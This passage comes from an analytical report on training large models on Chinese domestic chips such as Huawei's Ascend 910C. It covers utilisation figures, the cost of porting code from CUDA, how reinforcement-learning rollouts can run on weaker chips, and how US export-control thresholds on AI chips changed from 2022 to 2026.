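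With its initial open-source recipe, the team got 11.67% of the chips' peak. Communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent executing operations, mostly to combine results across copies and slices of the model and to pass data between pipeline stages. Exchanging tokens between experts took under 8%, which the team credits to the fast links in Huawei's 384-chip system. This exchange had been a much heavier burden on DeepSeek's H800s.

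Ordinary matrix multiplications kept the 910C's matrix units busy more than 90% of the time, but DeepSeek's sparse attention ran poorly. It saves work on long texts by picking out a few earlier tokens for each new one, so the chip has to gather scattered pieces of data. The arithmetic units were mostly idle while the chip gathered the data, and these operations took up about a quarter of the computing time.

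The team then changed how it split the model, improved the coordination between the Ascends and the CPUs that give them work, and rewrote the slowest operations, partly with an AI agent built for the purpose. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, nearly three times the original. The number of 910Cs needed to replace one H100 running at 40% utilisation fell from 4.5 to 1.5. Most of the initial gap was due to software, since the chips had not changed.

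China Telecom went further and designed a new model around the Ascend 910C. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes how the model, which has 285 billion parameters (17 billion active), was pretrained on 8,192 of these chips. The lab found the chip strong in matrix arithmetic but weaker in memory bandwidth and in vector arithmetic, the simpler operations between the large multiplications. It therefore gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones to reduce the number of small steps, and training ran about 10% faster. Avoiding pipeline parallelism increased training speed by another 16.1%.

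Some problems mattered much more on the large cluster. An Ascend depends on an ordinary processor to send it work, and if that processor is busy, the Ascend starts late and the other chips have to wait for it. Reserving processor cores for training raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips, but by 5–10% on 8,192. A developer who tests on a few hundred chips could easily dismiss the delay as too small to fix.

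In one of the smaller training runs on domestic hardware, the Chinese developer Zhipu trained the image generator GLM-Image on Huawei servers. ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다* (2026) reports that Zhipu's newly listed shares rose more than 80% after it officially announced its cooperation with Huawei. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to announce such projects.

The table lists the main cases. Its figures come from the developers or their partners, and no outsider seems to have inspected any of the clusters.

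| Model | Parameters (active) | Chips | Stage | Utilisation or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX, 2022 | 13 billion | 1,536 Ascend 910s | Pretraining | about 3%, including stoppages (estimate) | CodeGeeX |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Nvidia H800s | Full training | $5.6 million; about 33% (estimate) | CSIS |
| Ling-Plus, 2025 | 290 billion (28.8 billion) | Lower-specification chips, unnamed | Pretraining | 5.08 million yuan per trillion tokens | Ant Group |
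| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascends | Full training | 30% | Huawei |
| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | 50,000 domestic chips, maker unnamed | Full training | under 8%, or 16% per die, if the chips were 910Cs (estimate) | Meituan |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted 2026 | 1.6 trillion | at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | 34% | SLAI T-Rex; Feng |
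| Xing 4, 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pretraining | – | TeleChat to Xing4 |

### What it costs to move to Ascend

Most training code relies on Nvidia's CUDA, which Ascend chips can't run. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes what its team changed to train and serve the model, which reads and generates images, entirely on Ascends. The routine part was easy because one extra line at the start of each program redirects calls meant for an Nvidia chip, so the team didn't have to edit them one by one.

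The harder part was replacing code that earlier engineers had written by hand for speed. The model's mixture-of-experts layers used one such routine, written for Nvidia chips, which the team had to rebuild from Huawei's own operations. A component that decodes images needed an attention library that doesn't exist for Ascend, so the team rebuilt that too. The amount of work therefore depends on how much custom code a model uses, and frontier developers tend to use a lot.

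James Wang, who develops models at a Shanghai research institute, expects that moving his team's existing training process to Huawei's Ascend chips would add at least 50% to time and cost, according to VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet relaying the South China Morning Post. An engineer in Beijing who does this kind of work estimates that an open model such as DeepSeek's requires about a month of extra work by two or three people, because tools and support already exist. For a new design such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, he estimates about ten engineers would need more than six months.

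Both figures are guesses by individuals, and the difference between them is more informative than either number. Ten engineers' salaries for half a year are small next to the price of a large cluster, but a six-month delay is serious when competitors release new models every few months. The work should also shrink with each model, as long as the next design can reuse the code. A developer that changes its architecture every time, as DeepSeek tends to, would have to redo more of it.

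### Companies that still train on Nvidia chips

The most capable Chinese models still seem to be trained mainly on Nvidia hardware. Two unnamed industry sources say DeepSeek V4 was, as the first section reported, and VTC News, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Neither company has disclosed its training hardware. In July 2026, after LongCat-2.0's release, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that domestic designs had passed half of China's AI chip market but that Nvidia still dominated the largest training runs.

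Public announcements probably overstate the role of domestic chips. A company that trains on Ascends can expect praise from Beijing and perhaps a higher share price, while a company that uses Nvidia chips has little to gain by announcing it, especially if they were smuggled. The silence of DeepSeek and Moonshot is therefore consistent with the reports about them but doesn't confirm them.

Large Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips without importing them. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that the Financial Times found both companies training their latest models in Singapore and Malaysia. They leased computing power from the foreign companies that own the data centres, an arrangement US rules allowed at the time. The move offshore sped up after April 2025, when the US tightened its controls on the H20. DeepSeek was an exception because it had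 bought enough Nvidia chips before the bans to keep training in China.

Leasing a cluster abroad probably costs more than using a similar one at home, and it puts a company's most valuable work within reach of foreign governments. Alibaba preferred it even though it designs its own accelerators through its subsidiary T-Head. T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 chips by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026).

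This preference could exist even if domestic chips can train large models. If domestic chips are further behind Nvidia's in pretraining than in serving, it makes sense for a company with both kinds to train on the Nvidia chips and serve on the domestic ones. This division would last until Nvidia chips became too hard to get.

That may now be happening. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số* reports that in November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and that Nvidia said a day later it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The same month, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company's next-generation Qwen model was already training on T-Head chips. IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026) dates the statement to 19 November, three days after Qwen4-Max's general release, so he probably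 meant a later model. Alibaba expects to pretrain and post-train most of its future models only on domestic chips.

This is the most important claim to watch, because Alibaba is a leading developer that had good access to Nvidia chips. But the claim describes unfinished work, and Alibaba was preparing to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange when it made it. T-Head has published no FLOP/s figure for its new Zhenwu V900 chip, so outsiders can't yet estimate how many V900s such a model would need.

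### Physical limits, software and supply

The hardware of the better domestic chips can support large-scale pretraining. Pangu Ultra MoE and Xing 4 would show this even if Meituan's account turned out to be exaggerated. The chips' physical weaknesses mainly make some model designs slow. A developer can avoid those designs, as China Telecom did, or spend months rewriting the slow operations, as the Shenzhen team did.

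Software and experience explain more of these results. They are the most likely reason Huawei could train a very large model on Ascends in 2025 when DeepSeek reportedly could not, and why one team could triple the output of the same chips. Meituan began working with domestic chips in 2023, about three years before it released LongCat-2.0. A company that starts now can use better tools, but it will still have to learn how its model behaves on thousands of unfamiliar chips.

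This barrier has fallen quickly. Between CodeGeeX and the Shenzhen project, published utilisation rose from about 3% of peak to 34%. The 3% includes stoppages and the 34% probably doesn't, so the real improvement is probably smaller. The 34% figure is close to what DeepSeek achieved on H800s, measured against the 16-bit peak. It is unclear how much of this utilisation can be maintained on tens of thousands of chips, and the estimate for LongCat-2.0 is not encouraging.

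Scale has improved more slowly. LongCat-2.0 took about 150 times as much computation as CodeGeeX did four years earlier. That is growth of about 3.5 times a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of five times a year for frontier training. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Chinese companies may have done larger ones in secret, but on this evidence training runs on domestic chips have not been catching up in scale. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI's comparison of it with decentralised runs implies that it took roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 30 times as much as LongCat-2.0. The two models' test scores differ by much less, but scores also depend on data and algorithms, so they reveal little about the chips.

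To close the gap, developers would need many more chips, and supply is now probably the harder constraint. SMIC, which makes some of Huawei's chips, has struggled to produce them in volume, and the chips use more power than foreign ones, according to The Business Times. Developers also need chips from the same supply to serve their models. Wu says that demand "far outpaces our supply capabilities" in Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). Low utilisation makes the shortage worse, since a developer that uses 10% of its chips' capacity needs three times as many chips as one that uses 30%.

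Chinese developers can therefore train a large and useful model on domestic chips. There is no good evidence yet that anyone can train a frontier model on them at a competitive cost and speed. Showing this would require a run of around 10^26 FLOP or more, finished in a few months, with enough published about the chips and their utilisation to compare it with a run on Nvidia hardware. China Telecom is already training trillion-parameter models on Ascends, but parameter counts alone are not enough to show that the chips are competitive for frontier training.

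Supply may start to improve in 2027. Alibaba plans to start mass-producing the V900 in the first quarter. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* reports that Wu expects added capacity in 2027 and 2028 to make the pace of new models "more controllable". Huawei said in 2026 that it would need another year after releasing its new training chip to match what Nvidia was already selling.

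## What changes when models reason at length and learn by reinforcement?

Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), so pretraining is no longer the only costly stage in making a model. In RL, a model attempts problems and learns from the scores its attempts receive. Generating the attempts is inference, and it usually takes longer than adjusting the weights, so much of RL could run on chips that are poor at pretraining.

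### Inference before a model is finished

Writing synthetic data is the easiest such work to move to weak chips. An existing model writes worked solutions, and the developer trains a new model on them. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report from the start-up Prime Intellect, lists about 217 billion tokens for its model's first stage of fine-tuning, including many solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. At the speed Zuo and colleagues measured for R1 on Huawei's Ascend 910C, 1,000 of those chips could write that much text in about 31 hours. Developers discard bad solutions, so the chips would really have to write more than that. But the existing model's weights stay fixed throughout and no user is waiting, so slow chips do little harm.

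Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate text, called rollouts. The model's weights change after every batch, so the chips that generate rollouts must keep receiving new weights from the chips that do the training.

Developers also use models as research agents that write code, propose changes to a model's design and test them. Running the agents is inference, but many of their experiments are small training runs, which need arithmetic throughput.

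A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a user can solve harder problems, but its weights stay the same. This makes a finished model more useful but requires more decoding per question, so a shortage of serving chips directly limits such reasoning. It contributes to the next model only if the developer saves the answers as training data.

### One reinforcement-learning step

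*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), several of whom are Huawei employees, divides a reinforcement learning step into four timed phases. The settings of the INTELLECT-3 run are a good example.

First, the model writes 16 attempts, called rollouts, at each of 256 problems. This makes 4,096 rollouts in total, each up to 65,536 tokens long. In agent tasks, the model also runs code or uses other tools during a rollout and reads the results.

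Then a program scores the rollouts, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. Training uses the difference between each score and the average for the same problem. If four of 16 attempts are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from them. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Prime Intellect run that kept generating until it had a full batch of useful rollouts, which added to the inference work.

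In the third phase, the chips update the weights to make tokens from the better attempts more likely. The rollouts are already complete, so this phase works like a pretraining step and is limited by FLOP/s.

Finally, the updated weights go to the chips that generate. For the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 model, that meant sending 62 GB.

Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, but generation tends to take longer because it is mostly decode.

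### How long generation takes

In published measurements, generation takes from about half to more than 95% of the time in each training step, depending mostly on how much the model writes. Gholipour and colleagues found 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports over 95% when rollouts could reach 32,000 tokens or more. *EfficientRollout* (2026), *SortedRL* (2026) and *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) give figures in between. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 54% for an agent that fixes software, with another 23% of the time going to weight updates and 15% to starting the software environments the agent works in.

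| Workload | Share spent generating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly short answers | 49% | Gholipour and colleagues |
| Longer reasoning | 58% | Gholipour and colleagues |
| 8-billion-parameter software agent | 54% | Gao and colleagues |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 64% on average | *EfficientRollout* |
| Rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens | 70% of computing resources | *SortedRL* |
| Reasoning model | about 85% | *Taming the Long-Tail* |
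| Rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% (code), 91% (mathematics) | *History Rhymes* |
| Rollouts of 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | *History Rhymes* |

Most of these papers propose a way to speed up generation, so their authors had some reason to choose workloads in which it dominates.

Many chips can also sit idle during rollouts, even when rollouts take up a large share of training time. In one step that *EfficientRollout* describes, 99% of the rollouts finished within 30 seconds but the last took 123, so for three quarters of that time the chips were working on fewer than 1% of the rollouts. If the developer updates the weights only after the last rollout finishes, most chips sit idle until then. The chips still working handle very small batches, which suit a chip like Nvidia's H20.

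### Generating on one chip and updating on another

Reinforcement learning is easier to split between different kinds of chip than pretraining is. The chips that generate rollouts don't exchange gradients, and separate copies of the model can run independently. The only heavy traffic between these chips and the ones doing the training is the updated weights. *INTELLECT-3* reports that throughput rose in proportion to the number of generating servers once each ran as its own service.

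Several teams have tried this with H20s for generation and H800s for updates. The H800 has the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links, and in these papers it costs about 2.85 times as much as an H20. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the two groups in different data centres. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheduler that assigns chips to each job.

| System | Chips for generation | Chips for updates | Model size (parameters) | Result | Source |
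|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamRL | 32 H20s | H800s in another data centre | 7 billion | 1.23–1.31 times the throughput per unit of hardware cost of H800s alone | Zhong and colleagues |
| AReaL-Hex | H20s | H800s | 1.5–14 billion | At equal budget, 1.31–1.50 times the throughput of H800s alone and 2.29–2.76 times that of H20s alone | Yan and colleagues |
| RollArt | 64 H800s and 24 H20s | 32 H800s | 8–32 billion | Steps 1.12–1.37 times as fast as with H800s alone, at about equal cost | Gao and colleagues |
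| INTELLECT-2 | Volunteers' GPUs of many kinds | A central cluster | 32 billion | No comparison with a single kind of chip | Jaghouar and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-3 | 352 H200s | 128 H200s | over 100 billion | Same chip for both jobs | *INTELLECT-3* |

The gains are moderate, and the comparisons between H20s and H800s used models much smaller than frontier models. The comparisons also measure value for money, but a developer that can't get enough H800s at any price would care more about how many H800s it could do without.

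Yan and colleagues publish each chip's rental price and its cost per generated token and per training token. Dividing the rental price by the cost per token gives tokens per hour. By this measure, one H20 does about 95% of an H800's generation work but only 11% of its training work, so matching one H800 in weight updates takes about nine H20s, compared with the five to seven implied by the specifications. The published costs come to around a cent per token, so the unit is probably wrong, but that doesn't affect the ratios.

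Even that may overstate the H20's value. The results in the table imply that, for the same money, H20s alone achieved only half to two thirds of the throughput of H800s alone. If the costs per token held for whole runs, training entirely on either chip would cost about the same. Yan and colleagues say that training on a large number of H20s runs into scaling problems, as the difficulties of pretraining on many weak chips would suggest.

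Sending out new weights can also take longer on mixed chips. In the AReaL-Hex tests, it took 1.9% of the time on H800s alone and 13.5% on the mixed cluster, where the link between the two groups carried only 1.5 GB a second. Zhong and colleagues had a link of 80 gigabits (10 GB) a second between their data centres and lost under 2% of the time. Engineers can also hide the delay by letting the chips generate while the weights are being sent. Gao and colleagues did this for a 32-billion-parameter model and cut the delay from 157 seconds to under ten.

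The stronger chip is the better choice for some rollouts. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, two sets of chips that cost about the same. On mathematics problems, where the model writes long answers in a few turns, the H20s finished in 49–79% of the H800s' time. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the H20s' time, because the model had to read a new situation at every turn and prefill made up most of the work. Per chip, an H20 did 42–68% of an H800's work on the mathematics and as little as 18% on the game.

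The 42–68% is well below the 95% from the AReaL-Hex costs, although both concern mathematics. One reason may be that Yan and colleagues list a slower version of the H800, with memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second instead of 3.35.

Alibaba, where many of the RollArt team work, has used the system on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product Qoder. The run lasted a week and used five GPUs to generate rollouts for every one that updated the model. Even so, the updating GPUs spent up to 62% of a step waiting for rollouts. A developer that reserves its scarce strong chips for updates therefore needs enough weak chips generating rollouts to keep the strong ones busy.

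### Learning from outdated weights

To keep both groups of chips busy, developers run them at the same time. The chips that generate rollouts then use weights that are one or more updates old. Gholipour and colleagues call this policy lag. A rollout has a lag of two if the model has been updated twice since the version that generated it.

Lag matters because an update should correct what the current model does, and an old rollout may contain choices that the current model would hardly ever make. Developers compensate by weighting each token by its probability under the current model, divided by its probability when it was generated. A token whose probability rose from 10% to 15% gets a weight of 1.5. But very large weights make the update erratic, so INTELLECT-3's developers excluded tokens whose weight fell outside the range 0.5 to 5, which wasted the compute used to generate them.

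A little lag seems to do no harm. Zhong and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a lag of one and got almost the same rewards as with none. Jaghouar and colleagues found no loss with a lag of up to four, though their model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the texts were short. In the RollArt tests, allowing a lag of two instead of one sped up learning at first but made the model slightly slower to reach its target score. Allowing a lag of up to six brought little benefit, making each step at most 1.22 times as fast.

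Long rollouts make it hard to avoid generating with outdated weights. INTELLECT-3 sent new weights to the generating chips during rollouts, so several versions of the model could contribute to one rollout. It discarded any rollout that used more than eight versions. Without the mid-rollout updates, each training step took more than twice as long.

A slow chip makes the lag worse. At 50 tokens a second, a rollout of 65,536 tokens takes 22 minutes, a little less than one 25-minute step of the INTELLECT-3 run. At 10 tokens a second, it takes almost two hours, and the weights change four times before it finishes. Adding slow chips produces more rollouts but doesn't finish any of them sooner. The developer can speed up each rollout by running fewer at once on each chip, but then needs more chips for the same output.

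Generating and training software can disagree even without lag. *INTELLECT-3* reports that the two sometimes gave the same token significantly different probabilities from identical weights, which could crash a run after several days. Generating on Huawei chips and updating on Nvidia ones would probably make this worse, since the two makers' software rounds and orders calculations differently. Jaghouar and colleagues recalculated the probabilities on the central cluster instead of relying on the generating chips' numbers. This requires another forward pass, which adds about a third more arithmetic on the chips that are likely to be scarcest.

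### How many controlled chips this frees

Suppose an RL run takes 100 hours on controlled chips, 80 for generation and 20 for updates. This split is realistic, since 73% of the chips in the INTELLECT-3 run and 83% in Alibaba's large run generated rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues report about four times as much compute for generation as for training.

If a substitute chip does generation work at 0.37 times the rate of a controlled chip, replacing the 80 controlled-chip hours spent on generation takes 80 / 0.37, or about 216, substitute-chip hours. The same run then needs 20 controlled-chip hours instead of 100, so a developer with a fixed stock of controlled chips could do five times as much RL.

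The 0.37 ratio of the Ascend 950DT's revenue per hour to its Blackwell rival's is based on DeepSeek's serving figures, and it may not apply to RL. DeepSeek's chips took almost all their input from caches that the company keeps for days. In RL, each update to the model makes the existing caches out of date, and the RollArt system then rebuilds them for unfinished rollouts. This rebuilding is prefill work, at which the Ascend is weaker. But a run made up mostly of long answers to short problems needs little prefill and might suit the Ascend better than DeepSeek's serving workload does.

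The next table replaces the same 80 hours at other ratios.

| Comparison | Work per substitute hour, relative to the stronger chip | Substitute hours needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 and H800, mathematics | 0.95 | 84 | Yan and colleagues |
| H20 and H800, mathematics with tools | 0.42–0.68 | 118–190 | Gao and colleagues |
| Ascend 950DT and Blackwell, live serving | 0.37 | 216 | DeepSeek |
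| H20 and H800, game with many turns | 0.18 | about 450 | Gao and colleagues |

The developer saves 80 controlled hours in every row. The ratio affects only how many substitutes and how much electricity are needed. The saving depends on how much of the run is generation, so a run like the one with short answers in Gholipour and colleagues' tests would free about half of the controlled hours instead of four fifths.

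Moving the updates to H20s as well would be much less worthwhile. With the AReaL-Hex ratios, the 80 hours of generation take 84 H20 hours, but the remaining 20 hours of updates would take about 180. A domestic chip with more arithmetic capacity could do better, and the Shenzhen team's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that Ascends can handle such updates. But if the alternative is a chip like the H20, it makes sense to keep updates on the controlled chips while any are available.

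The mixed-chip experiments may also make the change look too easy, because H20s and H800s come from the same maker and run the same software. A developer that generates on Ascends has to keep two sets of software in agreement while the model changes every few minutes.

### Somala's argument

In a 2025 guest post for ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala, a former staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that US export controls did not account for this shift. The controls were designed to stop China from training frontier models, on the belief that larger pretraining runs drive progress. In his view, they left China with plenty of chips for inference, which had itself become a driver of capability.

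Somala describes a feedback loop in which reasoning models write good training data, the data improves the next base model (the pretrained model that later training builds on), and a better base model makes a better reasoning model. He expects research agents to add to this, because more inference capacity lets more of them work in parallel and each discovery helps with the next. Even a small early advantage in inference could then grow into a large lead.

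Somala argues that China is well placed for such a race. It had H20s, a stockpile of older Nvidia chips and its own chip designs. Many of its supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were really scattered groups, which are poorly suited to pretraining but can still run models. He wanted the US to ban H20 exports before inference became even more important.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that most rules for advanced AI, including the export controls, assume that pretraining scale is the main source of new capabilities, so they become less effective if developers find other sources.

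The evidence on RL supports much of this. Generation takes up most of the time in many RL runs, and weak chips can do it. Scattered groups of GPUs can share the work because rollouts are independent of one another. The INTELLECT-2 run used volunteers' machines, which waited an average of 14 minutes for each new set of weights.

The claim about hardware is too broad, though. Long answers do favour memory bandwidth, and Somala notes that DeepSeek's compressed cache makes short and medium-length tasks depend more on arithmetic. But he also says that long agent tasks suit older chips, and the RollArt results show that this isn't always true. At about equal cost, 208 H20s generated rollouts for a mix of agent tasks more slowly than 72 H800s did, even though the system reused cached text. Agents in everyday use are probably a better match for weak chips than agents in training, because a finished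 model's weights don't change and its caches stay valid.

Somala also suggests that efficiency could outweigh a shortage of hardware. If China had a fifteenth of the US's hardware but ran models 30 times as efficiently, it could do twice as much inference. The assumption of a 30-fold efficiency advantage is weak. He bases it on OpenAI's o1 costing about 27 times as much to run as DeepSeek-R1, but that figure probably compares the prices the two companies charged, which include their profit margins. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them too.

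The reinforcement learning feedback loop still needs a strong base model at the start. INTELLECT-2 began as QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. Two weeks of further training raised its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 76.6 to 78.8 and on a coding test from 66.1 to 67.8, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues conclude that larger gains would probably require better base models, or better data and tasks.

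INTELLECT-3 gained more, scoring 88.0 on the 2025 AIME against 82.0 for the version of GLM-4.5-Air that Zhipu itself trained from the same base. But Prime Intellect got the base from Zhipu and many of the worked solutions from another Chinese company. Inference can therefore help a developer catch up cheaply when others release their models. The result is weaker evidence that inference can advance the frontier, because someone still has to pretrain the next base.

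Somala acknowledges that research agents have a similar limit because they need training compute to run the experiments they propose. If a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, more agents on weak chips won't help it much.

### How developers divide their compute

How much a developer gains by moving generation to substitute chips depends on how much of its compute goes to RL. If RL takes a tenth of the developer's controlled-chip hours and generation is four fifths of that, the move frees 8% of those hours. If RL takes half, with the same share for generation, the move frees 40%.

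Published RL runs vary widely in size. *Taming the Long-Tail* mentions a run on a 32-billion-parameter model that took 11 days on 128 GPUs, or about 34,000 chip-hours. Alibaba's week-long run on more than 3,000 GPUs used at least 500,000. Prime Intellect used 512 H200s for two months, or up to 740,000 chip-hours, though this includes fine-tuning and tests as well as RL. For comparison, DeepSeek reported 2.8 million H800-hours for the whole training of V3. RL can therefore use a substantial fraction of the chip-hours of a large pretraining run, but these figures cover different companies' models, so they don't show how any single developer divides its chip-hours between RL and pretraining.

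Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving. Only a minority of the research money went to the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went to experiments and other research. The estimate doesn't separate RL from pretraining. RL's share has probably grown since, because reasoning models had only just appeared in 2024.

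If Chinese developers divide their compute similarly, experiments may matter more to them than either pretraining or RL. Many experiments are training runs, which need fast arithmetic, so a chip like the H20 would still be at a disadvantage. But most experiments are far smaller than a final run and avoid the worst problems of large clusters. A chip like the Ascend 910C, which is good at arithmetic but has trouble in large clusters, could run many of them if the results also hold on the chips the developer uses for the final run.

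## Which chips do export controls restrict, and do the rules separate training from inference?

The US rules on AI chips set no separate limits for training and inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes them, decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their hardware specifications. BIS has changed which specifications it uses several times since October 2022, and each choice affects training and inference differently. A limit on arithmetic speed alone makes pretraining much harder but does little to slow decode, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under such a limit.

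According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the controls since 2018 are meant to restrict China's access to both advanced chips and related AI applications. The government's stated aim is therefore broader than preventing training.

### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The first rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and items for use in Chinese supercomputers. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

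- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more
- it could exchange at least 600 GB a second with other chips, not counting traffic to and from its memory

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It does 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at 600 GB a second.

The rule allowed chips with slower links to have any amount of computing power, so Nvidia reduced the links of the A100 and H100 to 400 GB a second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. This limit came closer than any other BIS has used to separating training from inference, because fast links matter most when thousands of chips pool their gradients during training. DeepSeek was still able to train V3 on H800s.

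### October 2023: arithmetic alone

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced link speed with performance density as a criterion, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. The new rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023.

The rule's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. Without a limit on density, a manufacturer could split one strong processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and sell them together.

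| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

For the lighter class, exporters could notify BIS before a shipment instead of applying for a full licence.

The H20 falls outside all four rows. It performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 but with much of the arithmetic hardware switched off, so its density is 2.9. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.

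None of these thresholds involves memory or links, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100 and keep the full 900 GB a second between chips. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia had a reason to slow the links rather than the arithmetic. The 2023 rule gave it a reason to slow the arithmetic instead, which is why the H20 suits decode so much better than pretraining.

### December 2024: memory sold by itself

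The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The controls cover memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB a second per square millimetre. Each of the H200's six stacks supplies about 800 GB a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, more than three times the limit.

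The memory rule doesn't apply to stacks already packaged with a processor, if the package is mainly for processing. A Chinese chipmaker could no longer freely buy the kind of memory used in the H20, but a Chinese cloud company could still buy the H20 with the memory attached. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its semiconductor industry. Because decode depends so heavily on memory, the memory rule restricted inference on Chinese chips such as Huawei's at least as much as training.

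### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to export to China the H20 and other chips that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth had thus become a reason to restrict a complete accelerator. The government imposed the requirement by informing the company directly, without publishing a general threshold, and cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result.

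Three months later the government reversed its position. Nvidia announced in July that the government had assured it licences would be granted, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales by calling the chip only Nvidia's fourth best. He wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that bans would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. But a group of former officials and policy experts, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 would accelerate China's frontier AI. They stressed that it was well suited to inference, which reasoning models depend on.

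The two sides were partly ranking the chip by different properties. "Fourth-best" is a fair description of the H20's arithmetic, but it understates the chip's memory bandwidth, which was higher than that of the H100, which the US still refused to sell to China. Lutnick's other argument, about keeping developers on Nvidia's software, doesn't depend on the ranking. Keeping them there could be worth something even if the H20 is very good at inference, though it is hard to say how much.

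### January 2026: a limit on memory bandwidth

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The terms followed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny applications to send such chips to China. Now it reviews them case by case if the chip is below two limits:

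- a TPP of 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB a second

The H200 is about a quarter below both the TPP limit and the memory bandwidth limit. A chip at exactly both limits would do about 202 operations per byte at 16 bits, almost the same as the H200's 206, so it would resemble a somewhat larger H200. Because bandwidth is capped too, a chipmaker can't make up for the TPP limit by adding more and more bandwidth. The rules don't limit memory capacity or link speed, although applicants have to report both.

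Exporters also have to meet conditions on supply. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exports must not delay American orders. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product sent to US customers. This makes the new route difficult to use for chips designed only for China, since they have no US sales. The H20 probably can't qualify.

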